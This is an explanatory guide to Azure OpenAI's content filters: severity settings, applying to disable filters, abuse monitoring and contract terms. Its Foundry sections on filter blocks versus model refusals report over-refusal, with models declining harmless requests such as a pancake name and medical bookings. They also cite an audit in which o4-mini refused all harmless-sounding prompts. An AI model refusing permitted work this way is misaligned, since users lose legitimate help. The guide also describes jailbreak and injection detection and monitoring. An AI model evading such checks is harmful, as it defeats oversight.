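# How Azure OpenAI Customers Apply to Loosen or Turn Off Content Filters

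## What do the content filters block, and which settings need Microsoft's approval?

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, including the GPT series, through Azure OpenAI, a service on its Azure cloud. Customers use the models through Microsoft Foundry, a platform formerly called Azure AI Studio and then Azure AI Foundry. There they set up a model for their own use (a "deployment") and connect their software to it. By default, Microsoft runs a content filter on all deployments except those of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-transcription model. The filter is a set of classifiers, separate from the model, that score both the user's prompt and the model's output for harmful content and can block either. In its 2026 documentation, Microsoft calls a named set of filter settings a "guardrail".

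Every customer can make the filter stricter or looser within limits. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn it partly or fully off. In June 2026, Microsoft offered that approval only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program.

### How a request passes through the filter

Microsoft's June 2026 guide for the older version of the Foundry portal explains that an input filter runs before a request reaches the model and an output filter runs after the model has generated its text. Microsoft's October 2024 documentation page *Content filtering* describes what the customer's software receives at each point.

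If the classifiers give the prompt a score that the customer's settings block, the prompt never reaches the model. The software receives an HTTP 400 error (the standard web code for a bad request) labelled "content_filter", which can include the scores. In Microsoft's sample, the prompt scored "high" for hate and self-harm, "medium" for violence and "safe" for sexual content, and a true-or-false field beside each score shows whether that category triggered the block.

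If the prompt passes, the model answers and the classifiers score the answer. A blocked answer comes back with HTTP 200, the code for a successful request, so software that checks only for errors will miss the block. The "finish reason" field, which records why the text ended, will contain "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop", and the text is normally missing. When the software requests several answers at once, the filter can remove one and leave the rest. When the text arrives piece by piece ("streaming"), the user may have read the opening before the filter cuts off the rest.

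Answers that pass can still carry annotations, meaning the severity score in each category and a note of whether the filter acted on it.

The checks have gaps. In a chat, the classifiers check the latest user message for the four harms, according to Microsoft's June 2026 guide to configuring guardrails. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, in a copy from April 2026, advises customers to check the response for an error entry, which shows that no filtering took place. Microsoft's abuse monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse, runs alongside the filters under its own rules.

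### Harm categories and severity levels

The four harm categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Hate includes harassment and bullying as well as attacks on identity groups. Sexual content ranges from vulgar language to child exploitation. Violence includes weapons and stalking, and self-harm includes eating disorders. In each category the classifiers grade a text or image as safe, low, medium or high.

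Microsoft published detailed definitions of the grades in June 2026. For violent text they run roughly as follows:

- **Safe:** violence-related terms in news, history, medicine or science, and technical specifications of sporting guns.
- **Low:** violent scenes in fiction that do not glorify violence, and personal experiences of violence without violent intent.
- **Medium:** graphic depictions of violence and death, threats, and instructions for violent acts.
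- **High:** terrorist propaganda, plans for attacks, and references to stalking, forced labour or domestic servitude.

The boundaries between the four labels are not always clear. Microsoft names history as a safe context for violent terms but rates historical references to genocide as medium, even when the text does not endorse it, so a history lesson could be labeled either safe or medium. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and warns that quality may vary in others.

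By default, the filter blocks content rated medium or high severity and allows content rated safe or low. Microsoft's June 2026 list of default policies gives this threshold for all four harm categories, for both prompts and outputs.

### The five settings

In October 2024 Microsoft listed five settings for the harm filters. A customer chooses one for each category, and can choose different settings for prompts and outputs. The right-hand column shows the effect of each setting on a prompt containing a witness statement that the classifiers scored "medium" for violence.

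| Setting | What the filter blocks | Approval needed? | Witness statement scored "medium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | Everything above "safe" | No | Blocked |
| Medium, high (the default) | Medium and high | No | Blocked |
| High | High only | No | Passes |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but reports the scores | Yes | Passes, with its score |
| No filters | Nothing | Yes | Passes |

Suppose a law firm wants a model to summarise the statement, which describes a stabbing. A bare account would probably count as a personal experience of violence and score low, which the default allows. This statement scores medium because the witness describes the wounds in detail. Both the strictest setting and the default block it, so the firm gets an HTTP 400 error instead of a summary. The firm can get the statement through to the model by moving the violence filter for prompts to "high", which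 doesn't require Microsoft's approval.

The output filter then scores the summary separately. If the firm loosened only the prompt filter, a summary that repeats the details of the wounds could still come back empty, with "content_filter" as the finish reason, so the firm has to loosen both. It can limit the change to this task by naming a filter configuration in each request, which overrides the deployment's usual one.

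For this document, "annotate only" and "no filters" would let through nothing that the "high" setting would block. They make a difference only when a statement scores high. Microsoft's definition of high-severity violence includes references to stalking and domestic servitude, so a victim's statement in a stalking or trafficking case could plausibly get that score, and every setting open to all customers would block it. Approval therefore matters most to customers who regularly handle such material. For others, the loosest setting that doesn't need approval may be enough. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, an unofficial guide for insurers from January 2026, recommends trying that setting first for claims that mention injuries or anatomy. It predicts 70 to 80% fewer wrongful blocks but gives no measurements to support the figure.

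### What changed by 2026

Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, from December 2025, has the same five rows and the same approval conditions. By June 2026 Microsoft had rearranged them so that customers choose a threshold (off, low, medium or high) and, separately, an action ("annotate" or "annotate and block"), according to its guardrails overview. Only approved customers may choose "off". Others can replace the harm controls on prompts and outputs with looser ones, but cannot delete them.

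Whether "annotate only" needs approval is less clear under the new arrangement. In December 2025, Microsoft said that using it for the four harm categories required approval. The June 2026 overview lists "annotate" as an available action for models but neither repeats nor withdraws that condition, so customers should assume it still applies. "Annotate" is not available for agents, which are programs that let a model call other software.

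"Off" may also disable more than "no filters" did. In 2024, Microsoft described "no filters" as blocking nothing, whatever severity the filter detected, but in 2026 it describes "off" as disabling detection. An approved customer who wants to keep a record of the scores would be safer with annotation.

The June 2026 overview also contradicts itself in a way that could lead a customer to choose the opposite of what they want. Microsoft describes the "Low" threshold as flagging content at low severity and above, but calls it the "least restrictive" setting. It calls "High" the "most restrictive", although that setting flags only the most severe content. These labels are reversed for the behaviour described, because a filter that starts at low severity catches more. Microsoft's severity definitions from the same month repeat the error.

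The likely cause is that Microsoft uses two scales that run in opposite directions. One is the severity threshold, the lowest severity that the filter acts on, where "low" is strict. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a low threshold as filtering "at this level or higher". The other scale, used in the Foundry portal, is the amount of blocking. In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, students choose "Highest blocking" to get the strictest filter. The guide for insurers matches the portal's "High blocking" to low severity and above, and "Lowest blocking" to high severity only. The overview seems to use the first scale for its descriptions and the second for its verdicts.

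Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, described spending four hours with Azure support staff, who advised setting the filters to high to allow more severe content. When Kumar tried this, the filter blocked more, and setting it back to low let more through. This is one user's test, but it agrees with the portal's labels. Customers who want the loosest setting open to everyone can choose "Lowest blocking" in the portal, or a severity threshold of "High" when configuring the filter in code, and then check the result with a sample prompt.

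### Controls that any customer may switch off

Alongside the harm filters, Microsoft offers optional classifiers that give a yes-or-no result instead of a severity grade. Any customer may turn these off, or set them to annotate without blocking. As of December 2025 the main ones were:

- **Prompt Shields for direct attacks**, which detect users' attempts to make the model break its rules ("jailbreaks"). On by default.
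- **Prompt Shields for indirect attacks**, which detect malicious instructions hidden in documents that the model processes. Off by default.
- **Protected material detection**, which catches known text such as song lyrics, and code that matches public repositories. On by default for both.

Checks for personal information and for claims that the customer's source documents do not support were in preview and off by default.

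A customer can disable jailbreak detection without Microsoft's approval but needs approval to stop blocking high-severity violence. The harm filters still score the text when jailbreak detection is off, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself let harmful output through. Turning off protected material detection can leave a customer without cover under the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims over what the models produce. To keep that cover, customers must leave some of these controls on in certain uses.

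### Filter blocks and model refusals

Even with every filter off, a model may decline to answer, because OpenAI trains its models to turn down some requests. In an example from Microsoft's training exercise, the default filter does not block a request for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, but the model may hold back because of its training. On the strictest setting, the filter should block the request.

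A customer's software can usually distinguish a filter block from a trained refusal. A filter block produces an HTTP 400 error or the finish reason "content_filter". A trained refusal is ordinary text, such as an apology, and normally arrives as a completed answer. People who see only an apology on the screen have less evidence, and Microsoft's support forum shows that the cause can be hard to diagnose.

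Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, turned off all content filters and reported that GPT-4.1 still refused a prompt consisting only of the Japanese word for dorayaki, a filled pancake, in one script but accepted it in another. A Microsoft moderator said the likely cause was safety behaviour inside the model, independent of the filter. That may not fully explain the refusal, because the response had the status "incomplete", which would be unexpected if the model had simply written out a refusal.

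In April 2026, Mujtaba (2026) described refusals of harmless requests, including medical appointment bookings, in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*. The violence and self-harm filters were set to "Lowest blocking". A Microsoft moderator suggested applying for permission to turn the filters off and trying an older model, because the newer one seemed more restrictive. These suggestions address different causes, since turning off the filters would not have helped if the model itself was refusing. According to a reply in the thread, the refusals stopped when Mujtaba moved the deployment to another Azure region, which leaves the cause unknown.

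Researchers who test models through Azure also have to distinguish the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026), an April audit by a Microsoft author, asked four models to state their safety rules and then checked whether their behaviour matched. One of them was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When it was sent the prompt "How do I hunt down a human?", Azure's filter returned an HTTP 400 error before the model had generated anything. Mittal recorded this as a refusal by o4-mini.

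Counting filter blocks as refusals makes sense for measuring what an Azure customer would experience. It is harder to defend as a measure of whether a model follows its own rules, because when the filter blocks a prompt that o4-mini had said it would refuse, the block counts as o4-mini following its rules. On 450 clearly harmful prompts, o4-mini had a refusal rate of 94%, against 67% for GPT-4.1, and it scored highest of the four models for consistency with its stated rules. Mittal marked filter blocks in the data, but the refusal rates combine them with the models' own refusals.

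The filter probably does not explain most of the gap between models. On a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are not, o4-mini refused 100% and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B refused 30%. If both models ran behind the same filter settings and Mittal counted blocks the same way for each, the filter would have stopped the same prompts for both, which could be at most 30% of them. o4-mini's remaining refusals would have to come from somewhere else, most likely its training, and a customer with permission to turn the filter off would still get them.

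## Who may apply to turn the filters off, and why does Microsoft restrict it?

Microsoft calls permission to turn the harm filters partly or fully off "modified content filtering", or "modified Guardrails" in its 2026 documentation. In June 2026, Microsoft required applicants to have an account team or a place in an "eligible program", and also to meet "additional requirements". The same conditions applied to modified abuse monitoring, a separate permission to change or turn off abuse monitoring.

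### Account teams and eligible programs

Microsoft calls a customer a "managed customer" if it works directly with an account team, the group of Microsoft staff who deal with that customer. A small firm that signs up for Azure online will usually not have an account team. In its FAQ on Limited Access, the category for services that require registration and approval, Microsoft tells customers who are unsure of their status to submit the form and let Microsoft check.

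Microsoft does not explain "eligible program" or "additional requirements" on its June 2026 page. In an April 2026 copy of its list of questions, Microsoft restricts Limited Access services to managed customers, but invites everyone else to apply on the same forms and promises to contact them about "any opportunities to join an eligibility program". It names no program there and gives no conditions for joining one.

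In March 2025, membership in Microsoft for Startups, the company's support program for young firms, was not enough to qualify one applicant. Hussein (2025) wrote in *Managed customers* that the firm had a sponsored account through the program and a customer manager at Microsoft, and believed these made it a managed customer. Microsoft rejected the application with the single word "Unmanaged". The rejection came more than a year before the June 2026 page, so it does not show whether the startup program counts now.

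Customers cannot request an account team either. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, in its May 2024 version, states: "At this time, it is not possible to become a managed customer." Microsoft repeated the sentence in December 2025. In the list of questions, Microsoft says only that it cannot accept *requests* to become a managed customer. This is probably more accurate, since Microsoft presumably still assigns account teams on its own initiative when it wins a large customer.

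The June 2026 page omits the sentence, but the policy was still in force in May 2026, when *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) quoted Microsoft again refusing to accept applications for managed status.

These rules can shut out customers who have an ordinary reason for handling sensitive text. In *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, Garcia Munoz (2024) describes working with a non-profit that builds chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. In trials, the filters flagged some of its content as sensitive. Garcia Munoz had read that only managed customers could apply and that nobody could become one, and asked whether anything could be done.

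### How to apply

Microsoft has separate forms for the filters and for abuse monitoring, so a customer who wants both permissions applies twice. Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies and their contractors, has its own version of the filter form. According to *How to Disable Content Filter in Azure OpenAI Resource* (ManoharLakkoju, 2024), a support post by a Microsoft moderator, the customer submits the form, waits for Microsoft's confirmation and can then edit or disable the filters.

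According to the April 2026 list of questions, Microsoft expects three things on a Limited Access form:

- an email address at the applicant's organisation, since Microsoft automatically rejects personal addresses
- a use case chosen from the list on the form
- an answer in every required field

Applicants can use a feedback form to suggest a use case that is not on the list, but they cannot get access for it in the meantime. Microsoft's eligibility page and FAQ do not include the list.

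In August 2024 a Microsoft support moderator told Jeong (2024), in *How can I opt out of human review for my data*, that applicants must meet extra eligibility criteria and "attest to specific use cases", which means formally declaring what they will use the models for. In April 2026 the moderator who answered Mujtaba asked for a justification and an organisation's email address, and said that a "Gating team" approves applications according to the use case.

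Customers once had to fill in a separate form to use Azure OpenAI at all. According to a guide by the software company ayfie, it asked for the ID of each Azure subscription (the account that Microsoft bills), the type of organisation and the features wanted. Approval covered only the subscriptions named, so customers had to apply again to add another. The filter form may well ask for similar details, but the guide does not cover it.

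Microsoft says it will reply within 5 to 10 business days, or later in some cases. Successful applicants receive an email with the details of the approval and can start using the new settings immediately.

After approval, the customer still has to create a filter configuration and assign it to a deployment before any filter is turned off. Microsoft's May 2024 instructions show a configuration with the violence filter off and the other three categories at their defaults. In that example, the classifiers still score violent text, but a separate switch turns off the scores too.

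A law firm that handles trafficking cases could therefore turn off only the violence filter, and only on the deployment that summarises witness statements. A chatbot on the firm's public website could run on another deployment with every filter in place.

A refused applicant may apply again after addressing the reasons for the refusal, and Microsoft suggests adding information about the use case and the business. It also suggests contacting "your Microsoft account team" to discuss eligibility programs, which doesn't help applicants who were refused because they have no account team.

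### How the restriction moved

At first, Microsoft restricted access to the models themselves. CIO Dive, a trade publication, quoted an early Microsoft statement that developers had to apply and describe their intended use before they could use the models. That system was still in place in July 2024, according to that month's version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Only approved enterprise customers and partners could use Azure OpenAI. They could use it only for the use cases they had declared, and had to submit another form to add one. Loosening the filters required a further application, open only to managed customers and partners.

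Microsoft had dropped the general registration by February 2025, when a volunteer moderator answering Efff dd (2025) in *OpenAI per Subscription* confirmed that the old form was gone. A Microsoft page still listed Azure OpenAI itself as a Limited Access service in July 2025. In the April 2026 copy of that page, standard use needs no registration.

| Date of Microsoft's page | Who could use the models | Who could apply to turn filters off |
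|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Approved enterprise customers and partners, for declared uses | Managed customers and partners, with "additional use case restrictions" |
| December 2025 | Not covered on this page | Managed customers only, with no way to become one |
| June 2026 | All Azure customers, except for models designated as Limited Access | Managed customers and partners, or those in an "eligible program", with "additional requirements" |

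Microsoft can still restrict a particular model. In September 2025, for example, customers had to register to use OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Brady (2025), a program manager at Microsoft. Azure Government may also have kept more of the old system. Microsoft's undated form *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* requires customers to register all their use cases before they can use the models. This registration is separate from any request to change the filters.

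Microsoft opened the models to nearly everyone but kept the account-team condition for the filters. The description of the other conditions became vaguer. In 2024, customers could tell that the extra restrictions concerned their use case. By June 2025, when a moderator answered 坂井 (2025) in *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, the wording was only "additional requirements".

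As of 2026, the filter application may be the first time an ordinary commercial customer tells Microsoft what it uses the models for. In 2024, Microsoft already had a list of each customer's declared uses before the customer asked to loosen the filters.

### The Limited Access clause in the contract

The restriction is also part of the Product Terms, the contract terms under which Microsoft sells its online services. In the September 2026 version, Microsoft defines Limited Access Services as services that require registration and that it limits by its "eligibility and use criteria, as updated by Microsoft from time to time". These services include modified content filtering, face recognition, celebrity recognition and custom synthetic voices. The clause does not set out the criteria, so Microsoft can change who qualifies without changing the clause, for instance by adding "eligible program"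 to a documentation page.

Once approved, customers may use the service only for the purposes in their registration form, and must keep any commitments they made there. The information they give must be current, complete and accurate. Microsoft may ask them to confirm that it is still correct, and they have 10 business days to respond. If Microsoft requests more information to check compliance or eligibility, customers have 30 business days to provide it.

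The clause treats a customer who stops qualifying differently from one who breaks the rules. Suppose Microsoft approves the law firm to summarise witness statements with the violence filter off, and the firm later loses its account team. If Microsoft decides the firm no longer meets its criteria, Microsoft must normally give 12 months' notice before withdrawing permission. It can act faster for security, legal or system performance reasons, and the notice period does not apply to preview services.

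If the firm instead connects its public chatbot to the unfiltered deployment, it is using the permission for a purpose its form did not mention. Microsoft may then limit, suspend or end access without warning, though only as far as is "reasonably necessary under the circumstances". A customer whose work changes should therefore update Microsoft before using the loosened filters for the new task.

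### What changed on 1 April 2026

The 1 April entry in Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the change log for the Product Terms, records that Microsoft updated the Limited Access list "to include Guardrails for High-Risk Content in Azure Direct Models". Azure Direct Models was then the contract's name for models that Microsoft itself sells through Azure, including OpenAI's.

SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by a licensing consultancy, compares the old entry, "Modified Content Filtering/Abuse Monitoring", with the new one, "Modified Content Filtering/Abuse Monitoring/Guardrails for High-Risk Content". By September Microsoft had replaced "Azure Direct Models" with "Foundry Models sold by Azure", and its terms still included the three-part entry on 1 December 2026.

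The meaning of the addition is uncertain because, as SAMexpert points out, the Product Terms do not define the three items or explain how they differ. SAMexpert takes the change to mean that customers now also need approval to modify the default guardrails for high-risk content. This fits the list's purpose better than a literal reading, which would make the guardrails themselves the restricted service even though Microsoft applies them by default.

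It is less clear which guardrails Microsoft means. The phrase could be little more than the new name for content filters, since by June Microsoft was describing guardrails as "previously content filters." But Microsoft kept "Modified Content Filtering" in the same entry, which suggests the addition covers something else, perhaps safeguards outside the four harm categories. The June page does not resolve this. It links to a form for guardrails and one for abuse monitoring, but has none for high-risk content.

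The change probably makes no difference to a customer who wants to turn off one of the four harm filters, because that already required approval before April. A customer who wants to loosen any other safeguard on dangerous content should ask Microsoft whether the new wording covers it.

### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft presents Limited Access as part of its commitment to "responsible AI", its term for developing and using AI according to a set of ethical principles. On the June 2026 page, Microsoft describes its aim as "respecting the rights of individuals and society and fostering transparent human-computer interaction" and gives this as its reason for restricting certain models. It does not separately explain why it restricts changes to the filters. In the July 2024 version, Microsoft cited almost the same aims as its reason for limiting access, including the ability to modify filters.

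Protecting people's rights is one reason for Microsoft to review applications. A model without filters can produce threats or sexual content about real people, and those people have no say in the customer's settings. Transparency is a weaker reason, because users don't learn from a harm filter that they are talking to a machine or how the machine works.

Neither aim explains why the applicant needs an account team. The risk to other people depends mainly on what the customer does with the model, who can use it and what other safeguards the customer has. A sexual-health charity that has no account team could plan a safer use of the model than a large company that does. Microsoft asks for the use case on the form, so it could in principle judge every application on that basis.

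A Microsoft employee came closest to explaining the criterion in October 2024, in an informal forum reply to Nimmala (2024), *How to Disable Content Filter in Azure OpenAI Resource*. The employee wrote that customers with dedicated account teams could opt out because disabling the filters should follow the company's responsible AI principles, "to avoid potential mis-use". The reply omits the main step in this reasoning, which is how having an account team makes misuse less likely.

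The most plausible reason for limiting applications to managed customers is that Microsoft knows them better, though Microsoft does not give this reason itself. Anyone can write a respectable use case on a form, but an account team may be able to tell whether it matches the customer's real business. The team also gives Microsoft someone to call if abuse monitoring finds a problem, or if the customer has switched that monitoring off.

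The Product Terms partly support this explanation. Microsoft can more easily check that customers still do what they said on their forms when it has a regular contact. But it also allows these checks to be done through "self-certification Azure tools", which would not need an account team. The "eligible program" route also suggests that Microsoft sees other ways to vet an applicant.

Cost may matter as well. Reviewing applications takes staff time, and limiting them to managed customers keeps the number down. If Microsoft gives account teams mainly to customers who spend more, as large suppliers commonly do, the rule also reserves a useful feature for its most valuable customers. These motives are inferences too, and they are compatible with a real concern about misuse. But they would explain why a customer with a low-risk use and no account team cannot apply, which the safety argument alone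 does not.

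## What must a customer still do once the filters are off?

A customer allowed to turn off the filters must still follow Microsoft's rules on how it uses the models. Most of these are in the Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, 1 April 2025), which sets required safeguards and prohibited uses for all customers. Customers' contracts require them to follow the Code under *For Online Services*, the section of Microsoft's Product Terms that covers online services in general.

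Customers approved to turn off the filters must still meet the content requirements in Microsoft's Code, which cover everything that goes into or comes out of the models in Azure OpenAI, with no exception for approved customers. In the next sentence, about Azure AI Content Safety, a separate service for screening text and images, Microsoft states that the requirements apply "regardless of content filter settings". That phrase was already in the July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*.

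The Code also applies to other companies' models in Foundry, under a term Microsoft added in June 2026.

### Safeguards the customer must provide

The Code has eight general duties. These five matter most when no filter is running:

- **Controls on inputs and outputs:** "strong technical controls" that make it harder to misuse the application.
- **Testing:** thorough and continuous, so that the customer finds and fixes unwanted behaviour.
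- **Human oversight:** people who can supervise the application, especially where its output may affect someone's legal position, finances, job or safety.
- **Reporting channels:** a way for users to report abuse or other problems, and a reasonable response when they do.
- **Access control:** strong user authentication, and protection for the permissions on the Azure resource.

Customers must also watch for fraudulent accounts, tell people when content comes from AI, and obtain any consents that the law requires for processing data.

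Without the filters, a customer must do much more to control inputs and outputs, because Microsoft's classifiers no longer block harmful content. Microsoft doesn't define "strong" in the Code or name a tool that would be enough. A customer could keep the filter on "annotate only" and have staff review anything with a high score. It could also run its own classifier, or use Azure AI Content Safety with its own categories. Under Microsoft's rules, sending harmful content to that service for its intended purpose is not in itself a violation.

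Microsoft also has a tool that shows customers which users may be misusing their application. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced it as a public preview. The tool is separate from Microsoft's own abuse monitoring.

For a specialist application, access control may prevent more misuse than any classifier. An unfiltered model that only six trained analysts can use is much harder to misuse than one on a public website.

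### Example: a firm that analyses criminal evidence

Suppose a firm analyses evidence for criminal trials, and Microsoft has approved its request to turn off the violence filter. Its analysts use a model to summarise autopsy reports and describe crime scene photographs. The summaries have to describe wounds to be useful.

Microsoft prohibits content that "describes, features, or promotes graphic violence or gore" in both prompts and outputs. Read literally, that wording covers even neutral descriptions, so the firm would break the Code as soon as an analyst uploaded an autopsy report, even though Microsoft approved this work.

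The Code has a written exception, but only for three purposes:

- evaluating, training and improving "safety systems and applications" for the customer's use
- testing Microsoft's generative AI services, within its rules for security testing
- fine-tuning models (training them further) to prevent customers from generating prohibited content

Customers may use the resulting harmful content only for their own internal evaluation and reporting. The firm could argue that its evidence tool is one of the "applications", but that would only let it test and improve the tool, not send the summaries to a prosecutor.

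The firm has a better argument in the opening sentence of the content requirements, where Microsoft prohibits processing or generating content "in ways that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". If this sentence limits the specific bans that follow it, they apply only to harmful uses, and summarising an autopsy for a court isn't normally harmful.

The filter settings support this reading. The "high" setting, which needs no approval, lets through graphic depictions of violence and death. It would be strange for Microsoft to offer all its customers a setting whose main effect was to let them break the Code. Permission to turn off the violence filter would also be nearly useless outside safety work if this reading were wrong.

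The written exception suggests that the bans also cover harmless uses. Training a safety classifier on violent text is harmless, so Microsoft wouldn't have needed to exempt it if the bans covered only harmful uses. The opening sentence is also partly circular, because Microsoft counts any use that conflicts with the Code as harmful.

Elsewhere, the Code prohibits using profiling or personality traits alone to assess whether someone is likely to be a criminal. It exempts systems that use verifiable facts to help people assess someone's involvement in a crime. This suggests that Microsoft accepts the firm's line of work, but the exemption applies only to the ban on profiling and doesn't cover graphic content.

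Microsoft probably means to prohibit harmful uses, since its approvals would make little sense otherwise. But this is an inference, and Microsoft decides how to apply the Code, so the firm should mention the autopsy reports and photographs on its application form and ask its account team to confirm in writing that the Code allows them. An analyst should also check each summary, because a mistake could affect a defendant's legal position.

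The argument is much weaker for evidence of child sexual abuse. Microsoft prohibits content that describes such abuse "whether or not prohibited by law", so the firm shouldn't assume that approval for other violent material covers it.

### Identifying people by face or voice

Approval does relax one prohibition. Microsoft bars customers from identifying people, or verifying who they are, by their faces, voices or other physical or behavioural characteristics, except "to the extent" that it has approved the customer for modified content filtering or modified abuse monitoring. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* limited the exception to media, entertainment and accessibility uses listed on the Limited Access form.

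It is odd that permission to turn off a violence filter affects face recognition. The older wording suggests that this is because Microsoft used the application form to decide which identification uses to allow. The phrase "to the extent" also suggests that approval for one purpose doesn't cover others, and the Limited Access terms restrict customers to the purposes on their forms. If the evidence firm's form mentions only autopsy reports and crime scenes, the firm shouldn't start matching suspects' faces.

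Approval doesn't lift these prohibitions:

- building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- ongoing surveillance, real-time identification or persistent tracking of people without their valid consent
- facial recognition by or for a state or local police department in the United States
- real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, by police anywhere who are trying to identify people in uncontrolled settings

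TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* reported that Microsoft's restrictions once focused on American police and that the company had extended the mobile-camera ban to the rest of the world. The contract separately bans US police departments from using Azure's facial recognition services, and Microsoft may immediately suspend a customer that breaks this ban.

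The work the evidence firm may do therefore depends partly on its client. It is not allowed to compare a suspect's face with CCTV images for an American county police department, regardless of what Microsoft has approved. It might be allowed to do the same work for a defence lawyer if its approval covers identification.

### How abuse monitoring works

The filters judge one request at a time. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, in four steps that Microsoft described in July 2025:

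1. **Classification.** Classifiers score prompts and outputs for type and severity of harm.
2. **Pattern detection.** Algorithms look at how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score.
3. **Review.** An AI model may check a sample of the flagged material. If its result is too uncertain, or no automated review is available, authorised Microsoft employees may read the material.
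4. **Notice and action.** Microsoft emails the customer if it confirms abuse. The customer can usually explain or fix the problem, but severe or repeated abuse can lead Microsoft to suspend or end its access.

Approval to turn off the filters doesn't stop abuse monitoring, which takes a separate application to change. Abuse monitoring also includes a classification step, so some scoring may continue after a customer sets a filter to "off". Since May 2026, Microsoft's contract terms have also covered the use of automated classifiers to look for violations of the Code.

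The evidence firm could easily look like it is abusing the service. It sends the model severely violent content every day, and the system's measures include frequency and severity. A human reviewer would probably recognise an autopsy report, but an automated one might not. Microsoft's description does not specify whether the system takes a customer's filter approval into account.

### Turning off human review

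Customers who don't want Microsoft's staff to read their data, or who have no right to share it, can apply for modified abuse monitoring. Jeong, for instance, wanted to process hospital records under a data agreement that Jeong believed required opting out of human review. Turning off the content filters wouldn't have helped, because Microsoft doesn't store prompts or outputs for filtering. The moderator who replied said that applicants needed a "low-risk use case".

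For customers with this approval, Microsoft stops storing prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring, and its staff no longer review them. Microsoft said in May 2026 that automated review may continue while the text is being processed. If that review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of further limits.

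| | Filters off only | Modified abuse monitoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the harm filters block content? | Not in the categories turned off | Yes | Not in the categories turned off |
| Can Microsoft review content automatically? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can Microsoft store flagged content for its staff to read? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the Code apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, and advises customers to be ready to answer its notices to avoid an interruption. To keep Microsoft staff from reading its clients' files, the evidence firm would give up having a reviewer there who could see that a flagged autopsy report was harmless. The firm would therefore need someone who could explain its work to Microsoft quickly.

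Approved customers can check that storage is off. On the resource's overview page in the Azure portal, the "JSON view" should list a capability called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". According to Microsoft, this entry doesn't appear while storage is on.

In June 2026 Microsoft noted that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring, so a customer's permission may not extend to every model. For generative AI features in preview, Microsoft may store data and have staff review what its systems flag, unless the feature's documentation rules this out. Customers with confidential data should check the terms again each time they change models.

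### Copyright protection

Under the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but not trademark claims, if they meet several conditions. For example, they must have the rights to the material they put into the model, and they must not use an output in a way they know, or should know, is likely to infringe someone's rights.

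Azure OpenAI customers also have to put specific protections in place, which Microsoft lists in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Every application needs a system message (standing instructions to the model) that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement. The customer must also test whether the application reproduces other people's material, deal with any significant continuing problem and keep a report of the results. The filter requirements depend on what the application is for:

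| Main use | Protected material detection | Jailbreak detection |
|---|---|---|
| Generating code | On, either blocking or annotating | On and blocking |
| Journalism, writing assistance and other open-ended text | On and blocking | On and blocking |
| Images, Whisper and all other uses | No extra requirement | No extra requirement |

A customer that only annotates code must follow any licence that the annotation cites. An application with several main uses has to meet the requirements for all of them. If a claim arises, the customer has to prove that it complied.

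Any customer can lose this protection by accident, because switching off either control needs no approval. A company that turned off jailbreak detection in its writing assistant to stop false alarms would no longer meet the conditions for that product. Setting the detection to annotate without blocking would have the same effect.

With the "asynchronous" filter, text can reach the user before the check finishes. If the filter later flags a passage as protected text, Microsoft does not cover it. Microsoft covers flagged code only if the customer follows the cited licence.

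Microsoft normally gives customers six months to add a new protection, but requirements for new models or features can apply from launch. According to SAMexpert's June analysis, the list was last updated on 20 March 2026, so a customer that set up its application before then should check it again.

The position is less certain for customers with permission to turn off the harm filters. The list of required protections doesn't mention the filters for violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm. But Microsoft separately requires that the customer has not "disabled, evaded, disrupted, or interfered with the content filters" while producing the disputed output. A customer who turns off the violence filter with Microsoft's permission has still disabled a content filter.

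Microsoft may have meant only the filters that affect copyright, since it would have little reason to specify which of those must stay on if turning off any filter ended the protection. But customers have to meet all the conditions, and this one has no exception for approved changes. The evidence firm's internal autopsy summaries are unlikely to lead to a copyright claim. If the firm also uses a model to write articles or marketing material, it should use a separate deployment with the filters on, because the condition applies to the settings in use when the model produced the disputed text.

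## How much does Microsoft decide at its own discretion, and what do applicants and critics say?

Microsoft has wide discretion over who gets permission to turn off the harm filters. It chooses which customers have an account team, sets the other criteria and can change them. Customers who already have permission are better protected, because Microsoft must usually give them notice before withdrawing it if they no longer qualify.

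| Decision | Microsoft's wording | Source | Limit on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a managed customer | "We aren't able to accept requests to become a managed customer" | Microsoft's FAQ, July 2025 | None stated |
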